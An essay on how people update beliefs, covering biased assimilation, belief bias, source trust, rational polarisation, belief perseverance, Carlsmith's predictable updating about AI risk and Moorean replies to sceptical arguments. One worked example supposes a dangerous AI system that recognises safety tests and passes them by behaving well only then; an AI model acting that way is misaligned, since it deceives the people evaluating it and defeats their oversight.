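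A second experiment, on the minimum wage, gave a stronger result. Information in favour of a rise moved opponents 0.86 points towards supporting one, and information against it moved supporters 0.56 points the other way. For a third experiment, Guess and Coppock surveyed 2,122 Americans soon after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. They looked for people whose views on gun control hardened when they read opposing evidence, and found no group whose views did so on average.

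Guess and Coppock acknowledge that a few people can move in the wrong direction even when the average does not. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes pushes people from a moderate position to a more extreme one, but not often. They distinguished this from the less worrying case in which someone with no settled view reads about a topic and forms a moderate opinion. Taber and Lodge reported that attitudes became more extreme, especially among people with the strongest prior views, but participants in their study could also choose which side's arguments to read, and many chose their own side's.

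There is therefore much better evidence that prior belief biases how people rate arguments than that reading those arguments pushes their views further apart. A reader may rate an essay as weak, object to it at length, and still shift slightly towards its conclusion.

### Belief bias in judging logic

The quality of a study may be partly a matter of opinion, but the validity of an argument depends only on its form. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Many people accept this argument at first glance: all mammals breathe air, whales breathe air, so whales are mammals. If we replace whales with crocodiles, the premises are still true but the conclusion is false, so the form is invalid in both cases. The error is harder to see in the whale version because its conclusion is true.

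Psychologists call this belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises, and varied both the validity of the arguments and the believability of the conclusions. People accepted roughly nine in ten valid arguments with believable conclusions, but only a little over half of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. They accepted about seven in ten invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and about one in ten when it was not. Validity clearly affected their judgments, but believability affected them about as much, and its effect was largest when the argument was invalid.

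A sensible habit lies behind this mistake. Someone who is sure that an argument has true premises and a false conclusion can infer that it is invalid, even if she cannot find the bad step. A person who doubts her own skill at logic can reasonably use the conclusion as a check. But the participants only had to say whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, and the truth of the conclusion is irrelevant to that question.

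### Judging a claim and its source together

Similar reasoning can justify some biased assimilation. An unlikely claim is a reason to doubt whoever made it. If a stranger says that it rained frogs yesterday, we have more reason to doubt him than if he says only that it rained. Two people with different priors about a claim should therefore judge its source differently.

Suppose a listener gives a claim a prior of 5% and thinks there is a 50% chance that its source is reliable. A reliable source asserts the claim exactly when it is true. An unreliable source asserts it half the time, whether or not it is true.

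In 2,000 such cases, the claim is true in 100 and false in 1,900, and half the sources in each group are reliable. When the claim is true, all 50 reliable sources assert it, and so do 25 of the 50 unreliable ones. When it is false, the 950 reliable sources say nothing, but 475 of the 950 unreliable ones assert it. Of the 550 assertions, 75 (about 14%) are true, and only 50 (about 9%) come from reliable sources.

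| Belief in the claim before | Trust in the source after | Belief in the claim after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 95% | 66% | 98% |

All three listeners started with the same trust in the source and heard the same words. The first now thinks the source is almost certainly unreliable, and the third trusts it more than before, though neither has been unfair. The first listener's belief in the claim nearly tripled, even though she lost most of her trust in the source.

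These opinions of the source then affect how people judge its next claim. Suppose the source makes a second, unrelated claim, which the first two listeners had both considered as likely as not. The listener who trusts the source at 50% will raise her probability to 75%, while the one who trusts it at 9% will raise hers only to about 55%, so they now disagree about a claim on which they had agreed. For the same reason, a reader who first encounters a writer's most startling prediction may discount everything he writes later, including articles she would have found convincing from anyone else.

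The same arithmetic fits the capital punishment results well. Suppose a listener hears one source assert the claim and another, equally trusted at the start, deny it. If her prior is 5%, her trust in the first source falls to about 3% and her trust in the second rises to about 63%, but the two statements cancel out and her belief in the claim stays at 5%. Someone with a 95% prior reaches the opposite opinion of the two sources and stays at 95%. The two listeners can therefore rate the sources very differently without their beliefs moving further apart, which is roughly what Guess and Coppock observed.

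### When the same evidence can rationally push people apart

In these examples, nobody moves away from what the source said. If two people give the evidence the same likelihood ratio, they must update in the same direction under Bayes' rule. They can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means.

Suppose an AI system behaves well throughout its safety tests. Two readers agree that a safe system would do this 80% of the time. They also agree that a dangerous system would do it only 20% of the time if the tests work, but every time if it can recognise a test and behave accordingly. One reader is 90% sure that the tests work, so he thinks a dangerous system would pass 28% of the time. This gives him a likelihood ratio for danger of 0.35, and his estimate that the system is dangerous falls from 10% to about 4%. The other reader is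 only 10% sure that the tests work, so she thinks a dangerous system would pass 92% of the time, more often than the 80% for a safe one. Her estimate that the system is dangerous rises from 50% to about 53%.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, worked out more generally when this can happen. They used networks of probabilities linking a claim to the evidence and other relevant facts, and distinguished cases in which two rational people should both strengthen opposite beliefs from those in which both should weaken them or only one should. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argued similarly about the Stanford experiment that people who evaluate evidence without bias could still polarise.

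This shows that people whose beliefs move apart aren't necessarily biased, but it doesn't show that any particular person was unbiased. Almost any change of belief can look rational if one has enough freedom to choose the background assumptions. The defence works for the two readers above because each had an opinion about the tests before seeing the result. If the second reader had trusted the tests until the system passed them, and only then decided that it must have been pretending, she would have changed her view of the tests to protect her belief.

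### Using the prior twice

Under the joint update, a sceptic can justifiably trust a source less because of what it said, but she can't then treat that lower trust as a new reason to ignore the claim. In the example, the same calculation lowers her trust from 50% to 9% and raises her belief from 5% to 14%, and it already takes her doubts about the claim into account.

The listener can easily make the mistake of counting her prior against the claim twice, once when she judges the source and again when she combines the claim with what she already believed. She finds the claim implausible, so she decides that the source is only 9% likely to be reliable. She then concludes that a claim from such an unreliable source should hardly move her from her 5% prior. If she does the calculation, she gets a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 3, and ends at about 6% instead of 14%.

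The loss from one conversation is small, but it builds up. Suppose five independent sources, each 50% likely to be reliable, all make the same claim. A listener who starts at 5% and updates correctly should end at about 93%. If she makes the mistake every time, she reaches only 17%. She may feel open-minded because her probability rose after every conversation, even though she still strongly doubts a claim she should now believe.

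Believers make the same mistake in reverse. Someone who starts out 95% sure of a claim will become too confident if he trusts a source more because it agrees with him and then gives its claim extra weight because of that trust. For example, a person who worries about AI may admire a forecaster's judgement because the forecaster shares his worries, and then cite that judgement as a further reason to worry.

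People's ratings in experiments can't show whether they are making this mistake, because a correct joint update would also lower their ratings of unwelcome evidence. Researchers would have to compare the changes in people's beliefs with the changes that their own stated opinions justify. The mistake is easier to prevent than to diagnose. A reader can judge a study's method before looking at the result, as some scientific journals ask their reviewers to do, and then keep to that judgement. If she has already seen the result, she can ask whether she would have made the same criticism if it had gone the other way.

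### Why trust affects whether people listen

All of this assumes that the listener has heard the argument and thought about it. In *Can arguments change minds?*, Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that philosophers too often make this assumption. John Stuart Mill expected wrong opinions to give way gradually to facts and arguments if people were free to express them. Dutilh Novaes replies that an argument has to pass two stages before its quality can make any difference.

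The first stage is attention, since people can't respond to an argument they never come across. The second is choosing whom to engage with. People come across far more arguments than they have time to consider, so they select sources partly by how trustworthy they seem, in both competence and goodwill. Someone who refuses vaccines may accept that a drug company's scientists are competent but suspect that they don't have his interests at heart, and so never look at their data. People work through the argument itself only at the third stage, and even then they may not change their minds.

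Dutilh Novaes illustrates this with two people who gave up the beliefs they grew up with. Megan Phelps-Roper belonged to the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation known for picketing funerals with anti-gay signs. She went to ordinary public schools, so she had met other views all her life, but they had made little impression on her. In 2009 she joined Twitter to spread the church's message and began to argue with David Abitbol, a web designer in Jerusalem. He and others knew the Bible well, and their exchanges with her became friendly. She started to care what they thought of her and to take seriously their points about inconsistencies in the church's teaching. She left the church in November 2012.

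Derek Black, whose father founded the white supremacist website Stormfront, was homeschooled and met few other views before college. When fellow students found out who Black was, most broke off contact, but a small group of Jewish students invited Black to their Shabbat dinners. Some of them argued with Black about race and IQ. Black would produce a dozen studies, and they would reply with many newer and better ones and explain the statistics. Black dropped one claim after another over a year or two, and publicly renounced white nationalism in 2013.

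Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and Dutilh Novaes claims only that it sometimes does. She points out that we rely on the converts' own accounts, and that a wish to belong among new friends may explain some of the change they credit to arguments. Both converts also already accepted that evidence should settle such questions, whether it came from scripture or from published studies. The same kind of trust can also lead people into bad beliefs, as when conspiracy theories spread among people who trust one another and distrust official institutions.

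The simple model of sources suggests why this took years. A listener who gives a source a 9% chance of being reliable has little reason to spend time on its arguments, and if she doesn't, she will never find out that she was wrong about it. She needs claims that she can check. Each time the source asserts something she knows to be true, the odds that it is reliable double, because a reliable source would always say it and an unreliable one would say it only half the time. Four such claims would raise her trust from 9% to about 62%. Abitbol's knowledge of the Bible may have worked like this, since Phelps-Roper could look up every verse. But building trust this way takes patience on both sides, and a dishonest source could do it too.

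### How far entrenched beliefs move

Several large experiments suggest that prior belief does not fully control how people judge arguments, and that arguing with someone who holds a firm view can be worthwhile, at least once they have agreed to listen.

The conspiracy experiments described earlier recruited people who were unsure about a theory. An earlier study, *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), recruited 2,190 people who believed one. Each person explained the theory and their evidence for it, and an AI system responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Most participants still had some confidence in their theory at the end. But the lasting drop suggests that evidence can weaken conspiracy beliefs, even though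 psychologists had often assumed that these beliefs meet emotional needs or that believers treat any contrary evidence as part of the plot.

One possible explanation was that people are less defensive with a machine because it doesn't take sides. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. All of them talked to the same AI model, but the researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points from an average of about 85 out of 100. For other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones, it fell by 5. The label made no significant difference, although many participants believed it. In the expert group, 45% wrote comments that showed they thought their partner was human, while 21% suspected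 an AI.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuade people, whoever presents them. That is plausible for the two labels they compared, an AI and an expert, but both are fairly respectable sources. Nobody in the study heard the same facts from a political enemy or from the organisation they accused of the plot. The experiment also had no control group that talked about something unrelated. Because the researchers kept only people who began at least 50% confident, some of the fall in confidence may be a drift back from an unusually high first answer.

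In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) studied political beliefs. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together so that nobody can later object to the method. This team disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both are equally rigid, or people at both extremes are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and could agree on only one, which was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

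The two studies had 6,181 participants. People rated the accuracy of a statement, such as that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, then read evidence for it and rated it again. The evidence was a single sentence about university research in the first study and looked like a blog post in the second. Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% of participants moved towards the evidence, and between 11% and 25% moved away from it. In the first study, conservatives moved 17.7 points on average and liberals 20.4, and the gap was smaller in the second. People with more extreme politics also moved slightly less, but a typical difference in extremity changed the result by only about one and a half points on a scale from −100 to 100.

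So strong partisans were nearly as willing to move as moderates. How much they really changed their minds is less certain. Participants had just read a claim that research supported the statement, and some may have raised their rating because the researchers obviously expected it. Bowes and colleagues raise this possibility, and they didn't check whether the changes lasted. It is also easier to accept a new fact about the economy than to stop supporting a party.

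Dutilh Novaes thinks the first problem is getting people to pay attention to an argument at all. In all of these experiments, the researchers had already solved it by showing the argument to people who had agreed to take part in a study, and most of them read it. Outside a study, they could have scrolled past. The work by Boissin and colleagues shows a small sign of this. Among people who finished the conversation, the label made no difference to how much they changed their views, but 47.5% of those who expected an expert dropped out, compared with 42.7% of those who expected an AI.

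## Adding an argument to an intuition, or replacing the intuition

Two people can hear the same arguments, arrive at the same probability, and still react very differently when someone refutes one of those arguments. One may have kept her old intuition and adjusted her stated probability, while the other's intuition changed.

This distinction comes from *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects one user's contributions to the forum LessWrong. dxu was trying to explain why critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, care so much about the details of his arguments. In dxu's view, Yudkowsky feels about AI roughly as a programmer feels about code that has to run without a bug on the first try, and expects failure before anyone gives him a reason to. People without this intuition need arguments to become worried, and dxu thinks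 they mostly treat those arguments as evidence that raises their probability of catastrophe without changing their intuition. If they find holes in the arguments, they return to their default. dxu also traces disagreements about who has the burden of proof, and about whether catastrophe requires many steps or can happen in many ways, to these starting intuitions.

Another user asked how a Bayesian could change a prior except by updating on evidence. dxu agreed that an ideal Bayesian couldn't, but said people aren't ideal and sometimes let an argument change the intuition itself. They are then much less likely to change back, because they no longer keep the evidence in a form that anyone could refute.

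### What happens when someone refutes an argument

Suppose Ruth and Martin both initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. They hear three independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Together the arguments multiply the odds by 64, from 1:99 to 64:99, so both end up at about 39%.

Ruth still finds catastrophe far-fetched, but she remembers the three arguments and puts its probability at 39% because of them. Martin no longer finds it far-fetched. If a friend asks him why, he says that people obviously lose control of things they don't understand, but he can't recall where he got the idea. A critic then refutes the arguments one by one.

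| Arguments still standing | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 14% | 39% |
| 1 | 4% | 39% |
| 0 | 1% | 39% |

Ruth is following Bayes' rule, provided that a refuted argument is not evidence for or against the claim. If it is evidence against the claim, as a poor argument from a brilliant advocate is, she should lower her probability below 1%. Martin's belief still depends on evidence that he would reject if he remembered using it.

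Martin may also count an argument twice. If a new essay repeats one of the three arguments and he doesn't recognise it, he will multiply his odds by 4 again and reach 72%. If the same happens with all three, he will reach almost 98%. Ruth would recognise them and stay at 39%.

Few people know what persuaded them as exactly as Ruth does. Someone who has read about AI for ten years may remember a dozen essays but not know how much each one influenced them. Most people are probably between Ruth and Martin, with a few arguments they can state and an intuition that has partly changed.

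The difference can make a technical debate frustrating for both sides. One of dxu's examples is the dispute over coherence theorems, mathematical results about how an agent must choose for its preferences to be consistent. Yudkowsky has used them to argue about how superintelligent systems would behave. Whether the theorems prove what he says matters a lot to someone like Ruth, because her concern may depend on them. Others think the theorems support roughly the right conclusion, but don't rely on any one of them. A critic who finds a gap in a proof may expect these people to become less worried, and suspect bad faith when they don't.

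### Jaynes's A_p distribution

dxu thought that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had described something similar in mathematical terms. In chapter 18 of his textbook, Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, imagines a robot that reasons by the rules of probability. Its work takes longer as it grows older and has more facts to go through. Human brains avoid this by summarising past conclusions and forgetting the details that led to them, and Jaynes wanted to give the robot a way to do the same.

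He asks the reader to imagine examining a penny carefully and deciding that it is fair. The reader would then give heads a probability of 50%. She would also give heads 50% for a bent coin if she didn't know which side the bend favoured. But if each coin landed heads five times in a row, she should change her estimate for the bent coin and hardly change it for the penny.

Jaynes represented this difference with what the explainer *Ap distribution* (2024) calls a probability about a probability. For a claim A and any number p between 0 and 1, the proposition A_p means that the probability of A is p, whatever else one may have learned. A person divides her belief among these propositions, and the probability she gives A is their average, weighted by how much she believes each one:

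P(A) = ∫ p f(p) dp

Here f(p) is the density of her belief at each value of p. Two people can have the same average but very different spreads, and the spread affects how far new evidence will move them.

The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient family of such distributions. Its average is a/(a + b). Each new success adds 1 to a, and each new failure adds 1 to b. Beta(1,1) spreads belief evenly over every value of p and suits the bent coin, while Beta(100,100) concentrates it near 50% and suits the penny.

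| Starting distribution | Probability of heads at first | After five heads in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 6/7, or 86% |
| Beta(100,100) | 50% | 105/205, or 51% |

The penny would have to land heads 500 times in a row before the probability of heads on its next toss reached 86%. This is still consistent with Bayes' rule, because the five heads have a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of heads on the bent coin's next toss, but only 1.05 for the penny's.

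A comment on the LessWrong post *the ap distribution* points out that the idea also appears in ordinary statistics textbooks, as a random variable that represents an unknown probability.

The device shows that a single number leaves out part of what a person believes. If two people both say 39%, one may have a settled view that a year of news would barely change, while the other may be guessing. It also shows how someone could keep a conclusion in a usable form after forgetting the evidence for it.

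However, it doesn't fully capture the difference between Ruth and Martin. Suppose someone tells them about the five tosses of the bent coin, and both move from Beta(1,1) to Beta(6,1). They then learn that nobody tossed the coin. Ruth remembers that the five heads came from that report, so she subtracts them and returns to 50%. Martin remembers only that his belief is now Beta(6,1), and he can't tell from the distribution which heads to remove. So a belief can be easy to move with new evidence but hard to correct when old evidence turns out to be false. For example, Martin might react strongly to next week's news about AI but not at all to the refutation of an essay he read last year.

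It is also hard to say what p would mean for AI catastrophe. A coin has a physical tendency to land one way or the other, and people can toss it many times, but humanity will not build advanced AI over and over. The distribution is still useful for showing how firmly someone holds an estimate, though nobody can work out its shape for AI risk by counting cases.

### Carlsmith on the gap between gut and head

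The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was in much the same position as Ruth for years. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls laughing when someone first mentioned the subject to him in 2013 and asking whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he read more and decided the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but it still felt unreal. He remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering if he was supposed to think that computers would one day cover it.

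At first Carlsmith took this as a warning that his reasoning might have gone wrong, since gut feelings can be more accurate than explicit reasoning. He still thinks that anyone who claims a belief without feeling or acting on it should wonder why. But he has come to trust his gut less on AI, partly because he kept feeling surprised by things he had expected. For example, in 2023 researchers put 25 AI characters into a small simulated world, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw a picture of it, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he had not doubted it.

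Carlsmith argues that a person who can predict that she will react this way should take the reaction into account now. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her overall probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

But GPT-6 is still far away and doesn't frighten her yet, so she guesses that the chance of catastrophe if it is scary smart is only 20%, which makes her overall probability 18%. When the model arrives and is as capable as she expected, she has a gut reaction and jumps to 50%. In principle, this inconsistency could cost her money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. She would agree today to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 proves scary smart, because she expects it to be worth $20 in that case. When the time comes to sell,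 she will think it is worth $50.

People can sometimes predict which way their beliefs will move, and Carlsmith doesn't claim otherwise, but they can't consistently expect their probabilities to change on average. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her more confident. The 1% chance of a 99-point fall balances the 99% chance of a one-point rise, so her expected probability stays at 99%.

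This limits how worried a sceptic can expect to become. If her probabilities are consistent, she can give herself at most a 1/x chance of ever reaching x times her current probability. Someone at 1% can therefore give herself at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. If she thought she had a 60% chance of reaching 2%, her expected future probability would be at least 1.2%, so her current probability should already be at least 1.2%.

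Some sceptics can still reasonably expect to worry more for a while. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is travelling down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their overall risk of death is 8%. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. The passengers should expect to see no sign and to raise their estimate to 10%. In the same way, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe may become more worried as it gets closer. But this justifies only a rise from 8% to 10%. A passenger who jumps to 50% must have learned something else or been inconsistent before.

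Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a report on AI risk, he gave a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Nearly all the risk came from those systems, so he was implying about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they arrived. When he imagined facing machines that could outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more worried than that. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

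### Whether the later reaction deserves trust

The calculation shows that the woman's two reactions to a scary-smart GPT-6 are inconsistent, but not which one she should change. She could raise today's estimate, or decide that her future alarm will be an overreaction and plan to ignore it. Carlsmith accepts that the second choice is sometimes right. For example, a person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now.

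Carlsmith calls the choice a judgement call, and generally sides with his future self, who will have seen more. A sceptic could reply that being close to something impressive may make people worse at judging it, as with the plane. Carlsmith's case is strongest when the person expects to learn something relevant, such as whether the systems deceive their developers, and weaker when she expects only that the systems will seem more vivid.

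Carlsmith's rule also applies to people who are nearly sure of catastrophe. Someone who is 99.99% confident of it must think there is at most a 1% chance that her confidence will ever fall to 99%. If she later looks at an advanced system and feels calmer, Carlsmith thinks she should take this as seriously as she would have taken new fear.

But people should not use the rule to protect an old estimate. A sceptic who once said one in a million might feel that she can't now say 10%, because she would have thought such a change almost impossible at the time. Carlsmith advises her to admit that the earlier number may simply have been wrong.

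He also admits that his own concern varies from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument seems oddly specific. One of his readers calculated how unlikely repeated swings would be in an ideal reasoner. Such a reasoner's estimate has at most a 2/3 chance of rising from 20% to 30%, and then at most a 7/8 chance of falling back to 20%, so the chance of going up and down ten times is less than half a percent. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, Ruth may report a lower number on Tuesday because she has temporarily forgotten one of her three arguments, although nobody has refuted it.

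### What each habit costs

Ruth's habit makes her belief easy to check. She can show her arguments to a critic, find out whether two of them share an assumption, and work out what to believe if one fails. But she may spend so long defending the exact wording of an argument that she never asks whether a better version would withstand criticism.

Her belief may also have little effect on what she does. She says 39%, but when she plans her career or votes, she may act on the feeling that catastrophe is far-fetched. This is a serious failure if 39% is right, but it protects her if a clever essay misled her.

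Martin is more likely to act on his belief, and he won't abandon it because a debater finds a small mistake in one essay. But he also risks keeping the belief when he should give it up. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) demonstrated it in two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all of them female.

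The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told them that they had done well or badly, then later explained that the scores had been chosen at random beforehand. The participants understood and accepted this, but their opinions of their own ability still reflected the false scores. In the second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the explanation also kept their mistaken impressions of the participants.

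One possible reason is that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student who thinks she did well may remember that friends often ask her for advice, and this memory still seems relevant after she learns that her score meant nothing. Similarly, once an essay persuaded Martin, he may have begun to notice bad news about AI, and that news would still seem to support his view after someone refuted the essay.

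The participants were judging their skill at an unfamiliar task, however, not a claim about the world that experts dispute. The experiments show that people can keep a belief after losing the evidence for it, but not how often this happens with arguments about AI.

Later experiments on misinformation found something similar with simple facts. In one, people read that a warehouse fire started near a cupboard containing paint and gas cylinders, and then read that the cupboard was empty. Many still mention the paint when they explain the smoke, even if they remember the correction. Corrections tend to work better when they include another cause for the fire.

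Ross and colleagues also report a fairly effective remedy from the second of the 1975 experiments. Participants generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves when the experimenters explained how first impressions survive after people learn that they are baseless. So it may not be enough to tell Martin that an essay was wrong. He may also need to hear that his intuition could still depend on it, and to ask himself what he would think if he had never read it.

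Sceptics can have the same problem. Someone who watched several waves of excitement about AI come to nothing may have a strong intuition that AI always disappoints. If newer systems do what the old ones couldn't, the earlier failures become much weaker evidence, but the intuition may stay just as strong. Carlsmith describes a milder case, in which part of him long assumed that using an advanced AI would mean typing very precise code, even though he had already spoken to Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

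People don't always need to keep their intuitions separate from what they learn. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of infants does well to let that experience change what she notices. She couldn't list every case, and her judgement would hardly suffer if one of the old diagnoses turned out to be wrong. An intuition that changed because of three essays is much easier to undermine, and someone in Martin's position could keep track of those essays with a few lines in a notebook.

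## When an intuition may outweigh an argument that seems sound

Sometimes a person finds every premise of an argument plausible and sees that the conclusion follows from them, but the conclusion still seems unbelievable. She then can't keep both the argument and her intuition.

### How much doubt a valid argument allows

She can't consistently leave things like this, as the earlier example of two premises at 90% and a conclusion at 5% showed. The general rule is about doubt, meaning the probability a person gives to a claim's being false. Her doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument can't exceed the sum of her doubts about the premises. For an argument with premises A, B and D and conclusion C:

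1 − P(C) ≤ [1 − P(A)] + [1 − P(B)] + [1 − P(D)]

If she is 90% confident in each of the three premises, her doubts add up to 30%, so she must be at least 70% confident in the conclusion. She could keep her confidence in the conclusion at 5% only if her doubts about the premises added up to at least 95%, which would put her average confidence in them at about 68% or less.

The limit weakens as the number of premises grows. If an argument has ten premises, each 90% probable, the 10% doubts add up to 100%, and the conclusion can have any probability. A reader who finds every premise very plausible and still rejects the conclusion may therefore be consistent.

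If she can say how likely she found each claim before she noticed that they were connected, she can use Bayes' rule to work out what to change. Suppose she gave three premises 90% each and the conclusion 5%, and treated all four claims as independent. That implies a 73% chance that the premises are all true. When she sees that the argument is valid, she rules out every case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. Her probability for the conclusion then rises to 16%, and her probability for each premise falls to 67%. The table shows the same calculation for two other readers.

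| Conclusion before | Conclusion after | Each premise before | Each premise after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 90% | 63% |
| 5% | 16% | 90% | 67% |
| 50% | 79% | 90% | 84% |

All three readers were equally confident in the premises at first and made the same discovery. The argument has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 for each of them, but the reader who found the conclusion least credible loses the most confidence in the premises. For an argument like this to raise an unlikely conclusion to 50%, the probability a reader gives to at least one premise being false has to be about as low as the probability she first gave the conclusion. If she started at 1%, she would need to be about 99% sure that all the premises are true.

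The figures are only an illustration, since real premises are seldom unrelated to the conclusion. But they show that she can, without being evasive, become less confident in plausible premises because of the conclusion they support.

### Moore's hands

The philosopher G. E. Moore answered scepticism with a comparison of this kind. Sceptics have argued that we can't know that there is a world outside our minds. Moore claimed he could prove there is one by holding up his hands and saying "Here is one hand" and "here is another". *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (McPherson, 2009) spells out the rest of the proof. If the external world did not exist, Moore would not have hands. He does have hands, so the external world exists.

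People usually answer an argument by attacking one of its premises. Moore instead argued against the conclusion without saying which premise was false. In a separate reply to Bertrand Russell, he explained why he thought this was enough. Russell's sceptical argument, as Moore understood it, needed four assumptions. Moore answered that he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than he was of any one of the four, let alone all of them. Philosophers now call this a Moorean response. A person who gives one rejects an argument because it is more credible that one of the premises is false than that the conclusion is true, even if she can't say which premise is wrong.

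Zeno of Elea's argument against motion shows why it can be sensible to trust an intuition over an argument that seems sound. Before a runner can cover any distance, she must cover half of it, and before that a quarter, and before that an eighth, and so on without end. Zeno concluded that she can never get anywhere. An Athenian who heard this might not have been able to find the flaw, but he would have been right to keep believing that people can run. Mathematicians later worked out how an endless series of shrinking distances can add up to a finite one.

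The Athenian might have thought there was one chance in a million that motion is impossible. By the earlier calculation, he would then have needed to be about 99.9999% sure of Zeno's premises taken together to give that conclusion even odds, and hardly anyone is that sure of a premise about infinity.

### Kelly on flaws that nobody can find

Thomas Kelly, who defends the steadfast view of disagreement between peers, examined Moore's reply in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision* (2005). Kelly points out that when a person looks for a flaw in an argument and finds none, the argument may have no flaw, or it may have one that she missed. She has to judge which is more likely, and that judgement depends partly on how credible the conclusion is.

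A well-known classroom trick starts with two equal numbers and derives 1 = 2 in a few lines of algebra, one of which divides by zero. A student who misses the error knows that she makes mistakes in algebra and has excellent reasons to believe that 1 does not equal 2, so she should conclude that she has overlooked something. If the same lines had led to an unsurprising formula, failing to find a mistake would have given her a fairly good reason to accept it.

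Kelly distinguishes a prediction from a policy to address the worry that someone who reasons like this has made up her mind before hearing the argument. Such a person might predict that she will never meet an argument that makes it reasonable to stop believing that she has hands, or she might adopt a policy of rejecting every argument against that belief. A chess champion can predict that no beginner will beat her this year, but she must still record the loss if one does. Similarly, someone who only predicts that she will never meet a good enough argument can still change her mind if she meets one, while the policy would require her to reject even an argument that ought to convince her.

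Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, holds that anyone who declares something a "Moorean fact" both predicts that every argument against it will be bad and adopts a policy of not checking each one, and adds that Kelly does not object to this. Doing both is reasonable only if the prediction is reasonable. Someone with good grounds for predicting that every argument against her having hands will be bad can save time this way, but if her grounds are weak, she will use the policy to avoid finding out that she was wrong.

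Kelly also considered what general rule could justify Moore. Some philosophers have held that when beliefs conflict, people should give up the one they are least confident about. Kelly had doubts about this rule, and McPherson explains what is wrong with it. A person in denial about a serious illness may be extremely confident that she is well, but her confidence doesn't make it reasonable to dismiss test results showing that she is ill.

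A better rule is to give up whichever belief is less reasonable to keep. Kelly accepts this rule but calls it close to trivial. A sceptic could also accept it and reply that his premises are more reasonable to keep than the belief that he has hands.

Kelly defends a reading that is about method. A sceptic starts from general principles about knowledge, such as the principle that a person knows something only if she can rule out every way of being wrong. When a principle like this implies that nobody knows whether they have hands, the sceptic keeps the principle and gives up the judgement that people do know this. Kelly replies that philosophers don't treat general principles this way elsewhere.

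Many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar case, a man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, and he has good reason for it, but he doesn't seem to know what time it is. Most philosophers kept their judgement about such cases and rejected the definition. Kelly's Moorean needs to claim only that a judgement about a case is sometimes secure enough to justify rejecting a general principle.

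### Whether the sceptic can do the same

Pickavance accepts Moore's verdict but not Kelly's account of the sceptic's mistake. If a Moorean may declare that she has hands and reject every argument to the contrary, a sceptic may do the same with his principle about knowledge. Besides, many supposed Moorean facts are general, including one of Kelly's own examples, that it is rational to draw conclusions about the future from past experience.

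Philosophers also often let principles defeat judgements about cases. Very few say that the sentence "This sentence is false" is both true and false, though that answer is tempting because the sentence seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. They won't give up the principle that no statement is both. In another example, most people would say that they don't know their lottery ticket will lose, but that they do know they can't afford a trip to France next summer. Yet if they can't afford the trip, their ticket will lose. Many philosophers would sooner deny one of these judgements than deny that people can extend their knowledge by valid reasoning.

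The sceptic's method isn't necessarily flawed. But Pickavance thinks the sceptic will almost never win, because the sceptic's principles about knowledge are much less plausible than the claim that people have hands.

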